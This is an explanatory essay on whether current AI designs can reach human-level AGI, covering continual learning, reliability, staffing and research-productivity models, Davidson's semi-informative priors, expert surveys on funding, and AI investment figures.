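Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, is the strongest candidate for a missing piece. A new employee gets better over six months, but a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it starts every task with the same abilities plus whatever notes it can read. Engineers can train it further, but training on new material tends to damage what the model has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

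Sutton thinks it is strange that the field treats learning as a separate phase. "All learning is continual," he told Sequoia. He also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by repeatedly resetting a few of its least useful units. If he is right, closing this gap may depend more on engineering than on discovery. But his new company is still aiming to build a trillion-parameter network that keeps learning, and Hassabis said in January that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*).

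*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to measure how far AI systems are from human-level AGI. It adapts the tests psychologists use on people to score AI systems in ten areas of cognition, with 100 per cent set at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories. The memory test doesn't allow external tools, on the grounds that they are workarounds that hide a weakness.

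Brockman replies that the workaround may be enough. He said that people two years ago would have thought models needed to take in enormous amounts of text at once, yet letting them write in a scratchpad has gone "unreasonably far". A person with a poor memory can hold down a job by keeping good notes. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support him, since Astra with fixed weights learned new games almost perfectly once it could keep its earlier reasoning. But when it had only its own notes, its score fell by more than a third, which suggests that notes leave out a lot.

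Those games also last hours at most, and it is much less clear whether notes could replace six months of experience. Brockman said in his interview that OpenAI's staff wrote instructions during 2026 to teach its models how the company does things, and that some of these now make Astra perform worse. He takes this as a sign that Astra finds better approaches by itself. It also suggests that written know-how can become outdated, and a model that relies on its notes has to detect when this happens.

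Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030, with AI systems helping to build their successors (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Today's systems could be an incomplete design for AGI and still help researchers complete it.

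### Learning from few examples

LeCun often points out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. A language model is trained on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. If it needs that much data to learn anything new, it will do badly where examples are scarce, as in most specialised jobs.

ARC Prize designed its games partly to test this. It counted how many actions about 500 members of the public took to learn and finish each level, and used the median among those who finished as the human baseline. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could solve the games.

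This is strong evidence that the current approach can produce fast learning in a new situation, but it's harder to judge how new the situation was. Brockman declined to discuss how OpenAI built Astra, so outsiders can't tell how many similar puzzles it had practised on. The teenager has also had practice, from sixteen years of watching things move and, usually, riding in cars. A fair comparison would count everything each person or machine already knew, and nobody has a good way to do that.

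Astra worked out the games by writing compact symbolic descriptions of the objects, the rules and its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in a newsletter post quoted by gleem in the online discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. He may have been right that such models are needed. But ARC Prize reports that Astra developed the notation while playing, so researchers apparently didn't have to discover a new kind of system to get it.

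### Reliability on long jobs

An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail at long tasks. If it has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step job only 37 per cent of the time. This might explain why Astra does much better on difficult mathematics than on AutomationBench. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that outside evaluators think inflated scores and opaque testing obscure how reliable the model is. They also say the record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts.

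Optimists reply with the same arithmetic. If the agent checks its work and catches nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate on the 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Ordinary progress may therefore make reliability improve quite suddenly, and no single discovery is obviously missing.

Agents' work is easiest to check where software can do it. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes must have made many errors, but a wrong proof doesn't pass a proof checker. Brockman says that when OpenAI was designing its own chip, with a month left before a deadline, the engineers let the model keep optimising the design without stopping to read its changes. They could do this because they had set up the design so that software could verify it. Most office work has no such check. If a report to a client rests on a misunderstanding, nobody may notice for months, and by then the agent will have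 based all its later work on the same mistake. Agents' low scores show that the problem remains, but not whether solving it requires a new idea or just another year of the same training.

### The physical world

LeCun mainly argues that language was the easy part. In Seoul on 12 October, he said the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to the Chinese site IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He accepts that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, which consist of fairly predictable sequences, but most real-world information is much less predictable. As evidence, he noted that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He proposes "world models", which learn physical cause and effect and use it to predict the results of actions.

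Driverless taxis are a partial counterexample. In Waymo's comparisons, which the AGI Society includes in its list of benchmarks, the company's cars have lower crash rates than human drivers. But these cars are specialised systems that work in selected areas after long preparation, so they aren't much evidence that a general model could learn to drive the way a teenager does.

A simpler reply to LeCun's objection is that human-level AGI only has to do intellectual work, so it doesn't need to fold laundry. This reply works well for accounting, but less well for the work of a maintenance engineer, who has to picture what will happen inside a pump, or a doctor examining a patient. It is uncertain how many jobs depend on this kind of physical understanding, so LeCun's objection is more serious for some definitions of AGI than for others.

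In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil expects that during 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots well enough to do simple chores at roughly human speed. If general models trained in the current way succeed at these tasks, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. It wouldn't settle whether today's systems are a workable design for AGI, and Erdil's median estimate for when all work will be automated is 2040.

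### How to tell whether a discovery is missing

Both sides first need to agree on what counts as a discovery. Some people think o1's long reasoning was a new idea, and others think it was reinforcement learning on a larger scale. If people decide whether an advance was a new idea only after it has worked, no result can prove either side wrong. One solution would be to set a cutoff date, so that "more of the same" covers only methods that researchers had published by the end of 2026. Since companies keep their methods secret, an outside auditor would have to confirm that a system used only those methods.

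The most convincing evidence would then be a year-long version of Nilsson's test. An employer would pick desk jobs at random from the whole economy and give each one to both a new hire and an AI system built from the fixed recipe. Both would get the same training materials and the same help from colleagues, and no engineers would adapt the system to the job. If the systems did as well as the people in the twelfth month, including on things they could have learned only at that workplace, no further discovery would be needed for desk work. Existing benchmarks can't test this, because they mostly measure what a system can do in its first hours.

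The opposite result would be just as informative. Suppose several generations of models, each with far more compute than the last, kept improving on short tasks but were no better after six months in a job than after one week. Scaling would then be improving the skills models start with but not their ability to learn on the job, and Hassabis would be right that the design still needs a breakthrough.

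## How staff and effort translate into dates

If today's AI systems are a workable design, the work that separates them from human-level AGI is a job a manager could schedule. With W person-years of work left and N staff, the job takes

T = W/N

years. Turing ran this calculation backwards to get his sixty workers. Suppose instead that 500 people have 10,000 person-years of work left, so they will finish in 20 years. Both numbers are invented, because nobody knows how much work AGI would take, but they make it easy to see how the answer changes under more realistic assumptions.

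### Why doubling the staff doesn't halve the time

The simple formula assumes that 1,000 people do exactly twice as much as 500. A common correction raises the number of staff to a power λ (lambda) below one:

T = W/N^λ

W is now the number of years one person would need alone. If λ is 0.5, doubling the team multiplies its output by the square root of two, or about 1.41, so the job takes 29 per cent less time, not 50 per cent less. Halving the time takes four times the staff. If Turing's sixty workers needed fifty years, a manager who wanted the program in one year would have to hire 150,000 people, rather than the 3,000 given by the simple formula.

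0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the right value for AGI research. It probably varies with the kind of work. A hundred people can test a hundred versions of a training method at once, but they won't be a hundred times faster than one person at working out why the best version fails.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave the best-known explanation of why large teams get less done than their size suggests. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes other staff away from their own work. Staff also have to coordinate their work, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows faster than the team. Doubling a team from 50 people to 100 raises the number of pairs from 1,225 to 4,950.

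Suppose ten programmers are two months from finishing a project, so 20 person-months of work remain. Their manager hires ten more people, who produce nothing for two months while each takes up half of a colleague's time. The team completes only 10 person-months of work in those two months, and all twenty people then need another half a month to finish, so the project is two weeks late. But if the original team had been two years from finishing, the same ten recruits would have cut the remaining time from 24 months to 13.5.

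Brooks's law is therefore a good reason not to hire people just before a deadline, but it shouldn't rule out hiring at the start of a project that will last decades, because newcomers need training only until they know the job. Coordination keeps taking time for as long as the team stays large, and this seems to have been what hurt Cyc when its company tried bigger teams.

Progress per researcher can also fall because people have already found the easy ideas. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in the other industries, products and firms they examined. In *The great productivity stagnation*, Warsh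 quotes their estimate that research productivity across the United States halves every 13 years.

If productivity keeps halving every 13 years, as that estimate implies, and the staff stays at 500, all the work they will ever do adds up to less than 19 years at today's rate, which isn't enough to finish the 20-year job. But productivity falls because researchers use up the easy ideas, so if progress slowed down, the fall would slow down too, and they could eventually finish.

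The finding also depends on measuring progress in doublings. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while a recent one adds billions, so productivity measured in transistors added would have soared. Falling productivity is a serious problem if AGI requires a number of further doublings in some ability, but the chip industry may be a poor guide if AGI instead requires a fixed list of missing parts.

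### Letting the staff grow

AI companies have been hiring quickly, so it is unrealistic to assume that the staff stays the same size. If it starts at N and grows continuously at rate g, there are N × e^(gt) people after t years. Adding up their work until the total reaches W gives

N × (e^(gT) − 1)/g = W

and solving for the time gives

T = ln(1 + gW/N)/g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10,000 person-years, 500 staff and 25 per cent growth, gW/N is 5. The logarithm of 6 is about 1.79, and dividing that by 0.25 gives just over 7 years. (Because the growth is continuous, a rate of 25 per cent means about 28 per cent more staff each year than the year before.)

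The table compares this job with one ten times as large, both starting with 500 staff:

| Growth in staff | 10,000 person-years | 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 200 years |
| 10% a year | 11 years | 30 years |
| 25% a year | 7 years | 16 years |
| 50% a year | 5 years | 9 years |

If the number of staff stays constant, a forecaster who underestimates the work by a factor of ten gets the date wrong by 180 years. If staff numbers grow by 25 per cent a year, the same mistake shifts the date by less than nine years, because the larger staff of the last few years do most of the work. This helps because the amount of work left is the number forecasters know least about.

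The date depends heavily on how fast the staff grows and for how long. The larger job, of 100,000 person-years, takes 30 years at 10 per cent growth, 16 at 25 per cent and 9 at 50 per cent. If growth at 25 per cent stopped after ten years, the job would take 23 years. If that growth continued, the job would need about 25,000 people by the end, which is plausible for a rich industry. A job of a million person-years would need 250,000 at the same growth rate, and it is less clear that so many capable researchers exist.

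Crowding weakens the effect of staff growth as well. If λ is 0.5, output grows half as fast as staff. With staff growing 25 per cent a year, a job that would take the original 500 people 20 years would then take about 10 years instead of 7, and a job that would take them 200 years would take about 26 instead of 16.

### When nobody has the design

These formulas all need a value for W, but nobody can estimate the work in a project without knowing what they are building. If AGI needs a discovery first, extra staff raise the chance that somebody makes that discovery in a given year.

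Suppose one research group has a 1 per cent chance each year of finding the missing idea. The group would need 69 years to have an even chance of success. Ten groups pursuing unrelated ideas, each with the same chance, would have a combined chance of 9.6 per cent each year and reach even odds in about seven years. If all ten pursue the same idea, their combined chance might be hardly better than one group's. The leading AI companies share one basic approach, so if it lacks something essential, tripling their staff could raise the chance of finding it by much less than a factor of three.

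A 20-year building job has ten years left after the first ten, but a search with a constant 1 per cent chance of success has the same expected wait after ten years of failure as it had on the first day. If the searchers don't know their chance of success, ten years of failure is some evidence that it is lower than they hoped, so their expected wait should get longer.

### Davidson's forecast from past failures

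One can calculate how much longer the expected wait should get, and Tom Davidson did so in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a forecast for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and heard nothing about AI except how much effort went into it each year and that nobody had built AGI. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

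The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Davidson counted 64 failed years by 2020, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance within the next 16 years. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth organisers a 50 per cent chance of AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years, which is too high for the start of an ambitious research project.

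Davidson therefore replaced the 50 per cent with a much lower "first-trial probability", which can be written as 1/K. He also included a setting for how quickly failures should change the forecast, which he called the number of virtual successes. With his usual setting of one, the chance for the next trial after n failures is 1/(K + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials works out as

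m/(K + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case where K is 2. Davidson's central choice for K was 300, which gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2 per cent.

The forecast depends almost entirely on K. A value of 300 means an even chance of success within 299 years and a 25 per cent chance within a century. Davidson chose K by comparing AGI with several kinds of achievement, though he called all the comparisons fairly weak. He thought the most informative one was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, then lowered the odds because the list left out failures. The best data were on famous mathematical conjectures, where an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, but he considered this the least relevant comparison because proving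 a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He settled on a range for K of 100 to 1,000.

With odds this low, 64 years of failure is weak evidence, reducing the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone in 2021 who thought AGI by 2036 was extremely unlikely couldn't justify that view just by pointing to the field's failures since 1956. Within Davidson's framework, they would have to think that AGI had looked many centuries away before research began.

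#### Counting researchers and compute

A year in which 50,000 people work on AI should probably count for more than one in which fifty do. In another version of the forecast, Davidson defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total number of researcher-years since the field began. He based this on a standard equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant. The left side is the speed of progress. Each advance makes the next one harder if φ (phi) is negative and easier if it is positive. Davidson assumed only that φ is below 1, because research staff grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. He also assumed that each 1 per cent improvement in A has the same chance of producing AGI. It follows that the chance is also the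 same for each 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years. The equation doesn't allow for crowding, since doubling L always doubles the speed of progress.

Davidson took 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, as normal growth for a research field. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI had grown by about 11 per cent a year. At that rate, a year of AI research contains as many trials as about two and a half years in a normal field. The past 64 years then count as 160 failed trials and the next 16 as 40 more, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8 per cent.

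Faster growth raises the forecast by only a limited amount, because it also increases the number of past failures. If growth stays constant, even an enormous rate can't raise the chance of AGI by 2036 above 20 per cent, since only 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 come after 2020. To get a higher figure, the forecaster has to assume that effort will grow faster than it did in the past, or that the early failures don't count.

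In the last version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the most compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Compute was growing much faster than the number of researchers, so Davidson had to convert between them. He estimated that one doubling of researcher-years was equivalent to about five doublings of compute, based mainly on how quickly better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to classify photographs. He then averaged the results with estimates based on the compute used by brains and by evolution.

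The chances of AGI by 2036 were:

| Trial | K = 1,000 | K = 300 | K = 100 | K = 100, ignoring failures before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column assumes that nobody had a real chance of building AGI before about 2000, when a computer with roughly the power of a brain first became affordable. Davidson combined the versions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reduced the weight of the versions that had assigned the highest probabilities to AGI by 2020. His final estimate of the probability of AGI was 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent, and 20 per cent by 2100.

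#### Objections

Davidson's forecast deliberately leaves out nearly everything that people have learned about AI since 1956, because he wanted a starting point that other evidence could change. He listed leaving out evidence about how close AI was to AGI as a weakness. In 2021 he thought this made the forecast's near-term chances too high, because the best systems then were far less capable than a person.

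By 2026 the same omission makes them look too low. At the end of the year, the calendar-year version with K at 300 will give a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. For the next 16 years it will give 4.2 per cent, the same as it gave in 2021. What AI systems learned to do in between makes no difference, because only AGI counts as a success. In one of his two scenarios for the compute version, Davidson cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. The compute version counts all the extra compute in GPT-4 as a series of failed trials, although many people reasonably saw the result as a sign that AGI was closer.

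Forecasters can choose K by asking how likely a field like AI is to succeed in its first century. That question is hard but meaningful, and answering it doesn't require imagining what the first trial was. This weakens an objection from a reader who commented on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the report. The reader called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability.

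It is also unrealistic to assume that a single success could have produced AGI as early as 1957. Davidson tested a model in which AGI requires finishing several independent parts. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, and the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent with one part to 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. This is because a project with many parts almost never succeeds in its first decades, so more of the chance falls in later ones. The model doesn't account for how many parts are already finished, though, and someone who knew that most of them were still missing would expect a longer wait.

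A comment on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues for earlier dates from the number of people who think about when AGI will arrive. If that number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of all the people who ever think about the question will do so during the last doubling, so anyone thinking about it should expect AGI soon. But people could have made the same argument during any earlier boom in AI. It also assumes that interest keeps growing until AGI arrives, and interest in AI has collapsed before.

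### How many people work on AGI

All these calculations need either a number of staff or a growth rate, and both are hard to find. Davidson had no direct measure of the growth in AI researchers, so he used indirect ones such as conference attendance and published papers, which suggested anything from 3 to 21 per cent a year. With K at 300, going from the lowest to the highest rate raises the calculated chance of AGI by 2036 from about 3 to 11 per cent.

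*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects that were explicitly trying to build AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. Almost all of the increase came from better searching. The later survey also used a database of companies and a website where programmers share code, and it identified 25 projects that the first survey had missed. This raised the 2017 count to 70, so the number of projects barely grew between the surveys.

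Most of the 72 projects were tiny. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Another 23 had roughly 5 to 15 people, 13 had 15 to 30, and two had 30 to 50. The midpoints of these ranges give a total of about 700 staff for the 68 projects. The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, and the largest of these had more than a hundred people each. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were trying to simulate brains, an approach that has contributed little to the leading AI systems of 2026.

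The surveys are also a poor measure of how many people are bringing AGI closer, because they were bound to miss some of the most important work. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning (the use of large neural networks) unless they said they were trying to build AGI, since including them all would have swamped the results. They classed Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as narrow AI. Yet its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, which probably did more for progress towards AGI than most of the projects on the list.

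The leading laboratories now have far more staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. That is several times as many people as the 68 smaller projects of 2020 had combined.

These employees include sales staff, lawyers and others who don't do research. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and much of the hiring may have gone into serving customers. The growth rate is also unreliable in a formula, because Anthropic's staff grew about 2.7-fold a year over those 21 months, and at that pace it would employ more than 100 million people by 2036.

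Headcounts also hide large differences in cost. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month. That is about nine times what Goertzel budgeted in 2010, and his $25 million budget would pay about twenty Anthropic employees for one year. Much of the difference is company shares, and higher pay doesn't mean that each person does proportionally more work. Anthropic still spends less on staff than on computing. EconoTimes reports that it spent $3.2 billion on staff and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Headcounts don't show this difference either, though a researcher with a huge computing budget can run experiments that one in a small project could only plan.

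AI agents now do some of the work too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working interactively with employees put in six hours for every hour the employees worked. An agent's hour and a person's hour may produce very different amounts, so this isn't equivalent to a sevenfold increase in staff. People also have to check the results. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and they identify human attention as the bottleneck. Brooks's coordination problem therefore affects small teams as well, because one person with many agents can have more work to track than a manager once had with a whole department.

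## Would more money bring AGI sooner? Expert answers and later spending

Anthropic can employ thousands of people because investors and customers pay for them, so a forecast based on staff is partly a forecast about money. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, asked 21 specialists how much difference money would make. They ran the survey at AGI-09, a conference on human-level AI in Washington in March 2009. Ben Goertzel, the first author, was looking for $25 million the following year.

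### Dates with and without $100 billion

All but four of the 21 participants were doing AI research. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations. Participants were asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. They gave dates for existing funding and for an extra $100 billion a year, though a typo made this $1 billion on some forms.

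*AGI-09 Survey*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when human-level AI might arrive, reports that the median participant gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. The extra money moved the answers by only a few years. The typing error makes that result harder to interpret, because the two sums differ by a factor of a hundred. But even the smaller sum, $1 billion a year, would have paid for 200 projects of the size Goertzel wanted.

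Someone who thinks money speeds up research could still give this answer if they expect funding to grow quickly anyway. A job of 100,000 person-years takes about 16 years if a staff of 500 grows continuously at 25 per cent a year (about 28 per cent more people each year). Starting with 1,000 people instead saves less than three years, because most of the work happens near the end, when the staff is large either way. But starting with 5,000 saves more than eight years, and $100 billion a year could have increased the number of AGI researchers in 2009 far more than tenfold. The participants' comments also suggest that they had other reasons for their answer.

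AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half of 60 people from the 2011 AGI conference expected AGI before 2030. AI Impacts warns that people who attend such a conference are probably much more optimistic about dates than other AI researchers. In a poll at AI@50, a 2006 academic conference where few attendees worked on AGI, 41 per cent said computers would take more than 50 years to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would.

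This selection probably affected the answers about money too. Most people at AGI-09 had chosen to work on AGI when it had very little funding, a choice that makes more sense for someone who thinks a small group with the right idea can succeed.

### Why the participants doubted that money would help

Many participants thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated and capable researchers, and that these didn't depend on massive funding. McCarthy had similarly said that the Einsteins were needed first. Others thought huge sums would do harm. One predicted that "many scholars would focus on making money and administration", and another that massive funding "increases corruption in a field and its oppression of dissenting views". A participant who saw AGI as mainly a problem of tools pointed out that people build new tools with earlier ones, which takes time even in a crash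 programme.

Many participants also feared that funders would give the money to the wrong groups, and several recalled well-funded efforts with a single guiding idea that had failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project. Participants preferred modest sums for a variety of groups. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic paper on the survey, reports particular scepticism about massive funding for relatively few approaches. Goertzel's own appeal is consistent with these views, since he was asking for a modest sum.

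Goertzel and his co-authors argue that the experts' doubts were very likely sincere, because the experts would benefit most from more funding. But they might not have benefited. A field with $100 billion a year would attract famous professors and large companies, which might make it harder for a PhD student with an unusual design to get noticed.

### What if AI had had half the money?

AI Impacts later put an easier question to a larger and more typical group. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) covers researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They had to imagine that one input to AI research had been scarcer over the previous decade, and to estimate how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been. For funding, the example was a laboratory with $10 million a year instead of $20 million. Each person answered for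 three of five inputs. AI Impacts repeated the questions six years later in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which had 738 respondents in total, though each saw only some of the questions. The median answers were:

| Change over the past decade | Lost progress, 2016 survey (number of answers) | Lost progress, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% (71) | 25% |
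| Half the funding | 40% (68) | 35% |
| Half the work on training data | 40% (71) | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% (59) | 50% |
| Computing costs fall fivefold, not twentyfold | 50% (64) | 60% |

The hardware question describes a bigger cut than the funding question. If computing costs had fallen only fivefold, a computer at the end of the decade would have cost four times as much as it did, so the same budget would have bought a quarter of the computing. The higher figure for hardware is therefore weak evidence that researchers thought cheap computers mattered more than money. The losses also overlap, because funding pays for both researchers and computers.

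The 2016 answer on researchers happens to fit the square-root allowance for crowding, under which halving the staff would reduce the work done by 29 per cent.

The answers on funding imply that more money would speed up progress much more than the AGI-09 participants expected. If half the money produces 60 per cent of the progress, and the same ratio holds for every further halving or doubling, ten times the money would produce about 5.5 times the progress. The 31 years from 2009 to the participants' median date of 2040 would then shrink to less than six. But the respondents were thinking about a moderate cut, which may be a poor guide to the effect of a large increase. Losing half the budget stops projects that somebody has already judged worth doing, while a tenfold increase has to fund many that nobody has proposed yet.

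These answers are also guesses about a history that didn't happen, and they varied widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues included the questions in a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Respondents again thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most. But so many answered 0 or 100 per cent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the questions.

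### What companies and governments have spent

Investment in AI since 2009 has made $100 billion a year look less extravagant. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. The total was $581.7 billion, according to The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs*. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* reports that investment has grown roughly 40-fold since 2013, which implies a 2013 figure of about $15 billion.

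These totals include mergers and acquisitions, so some of the money went to existing shareholders rather than to research. Private investment alone was $344.7 billion in 2025, up from about $150 billion the year before.

Capital spending is a better guide to what companies have built. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the technology writer Charles Fitzgerald (2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report to investors. They spent about $250 billion in 2024. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, including about $220 billion by Amazon, the largest spender, and planned to spend more in 2027. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter.

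Governments have spent far less. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024. American private investment in 2025 alone was 14 times as much.

It is hard to determine how much of the companies' spending goes to research. Google told investors that about 65 per cent of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment and 35 per cent to data centres. These figures don't separate computers used to train experimental models from those used to answer customers' questions, and the same machine can do both.

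Adjusted for inflation, $100 billion in 2009 is about $150 billion in 2026. The four companies would match the survey's hypothetical if about a fifth of their 2026 capital spending supported AI research. That is plausible, but research would still have had such a budget for only a year or two, whereas the participants imagined it starting in 2009.

### How the 2009 reasons have held up

The fear that funders would choose badly looks well founded, partly because of the participants' own recommendations. A strong majority favoured "integrative designs", which combine several methods as CogPrime does. The survey also listed specific techniques, including neural networks, but none had strong support from more than a few people. Probability theory had the most supporters. If a government had set up a $100 billion programme in 2009 and followed this advice, most of the money would probably have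 gone to designs that contributed little to the leading systems of 2026. Spreading the money widely, as several participants also advised, would at least have given neural networks a share.

One approach eventually received most of the money, as they had feared, but investors waited until it had started to work. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI after GPT-2, while Japan's government paid for the Fifth Generation project before anyone had shown that faster logic would produce intelligence. Stanford HAI describes AI investment as heavily concentrated in a small number of countries, companies and deals. This concentration could still be an expensive mistake if large neural networks lack something essential.

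Participants who expected the crucial ideas to come from a few people were mostly right. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto used two graphics cards to build the network that transformed image classification, and eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. But a funder in 2009 couldn't have known which people to pay, and nobody learned how valuable the transformer was until companies had spent far more on larger versions. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what limits their work and found evidence against the popular view that compute is the main barrier.

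Tools took time to develop, but more money could have shortened some of the wait. According to the 2016 survey, computing costs fell twentyfold over ten years. At that rate, GPT-4's training run, which cost more than $100 million and finished in 2022, would have cost about $5 billion in 2009. A programme could have afforded that on $100 billion a year, but not on $1 billion. Neither budget could have bought the transformer, which nobody had invented yet, or the text people put online over the next 13 years.

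There is less evidence about administrators and dissent. AI companies have hired many managers, lawyers and sales staff, but this hasn't stopped progress. In the 2023 survey, 60 per cent of researchers said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17 per cent said the first half. Some people who doubt that scaling is enough do get money, including Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton for their new companies. But they were already famous, and a little-known researcher with the same doubts may find it much harder to raise money.

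#### The Turing test arrives early

The Turing-test dates are easier to check than the reasons. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, interrogators chose it over the real human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time, well below Turing's limit of 70 per cent.

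This was 15 years before the AGI-09 participants' median date, but they may have had a different test in mind. Some had asked which version the question meant, and the organisers encouraged them to think of a one-hour conversation, because chatbots might use tricks to get through a five-minute one. GPT-4.5 also did much worse without its instructions, which fits a participant's remark in 2009 that a machine would have to "fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies" to pass.

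If the five-minute result counts, even a group selected for optimism predicted too late a date, and they were off by more than the few years they thought massive funding would save. The unexpected growth in spending could explain the difference, but their original date could also have been wrong at any level of funding.

### Money follows progress as well as producing it

Spending on AI and the abilities of AI systems have both risen enormously since 2012, but they could have risen together even if the money had achieved nothing, because progress attracts money. Google bought DeepMind a month after the Atari results, and Goertzel said that designs like his became much easier to fund after ChatGPT. Money also comes from customers. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses as demand for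 AI increased. Money that a company spends to serve those customers is a result of earlier progress, and only some of it helps to produce more progress.

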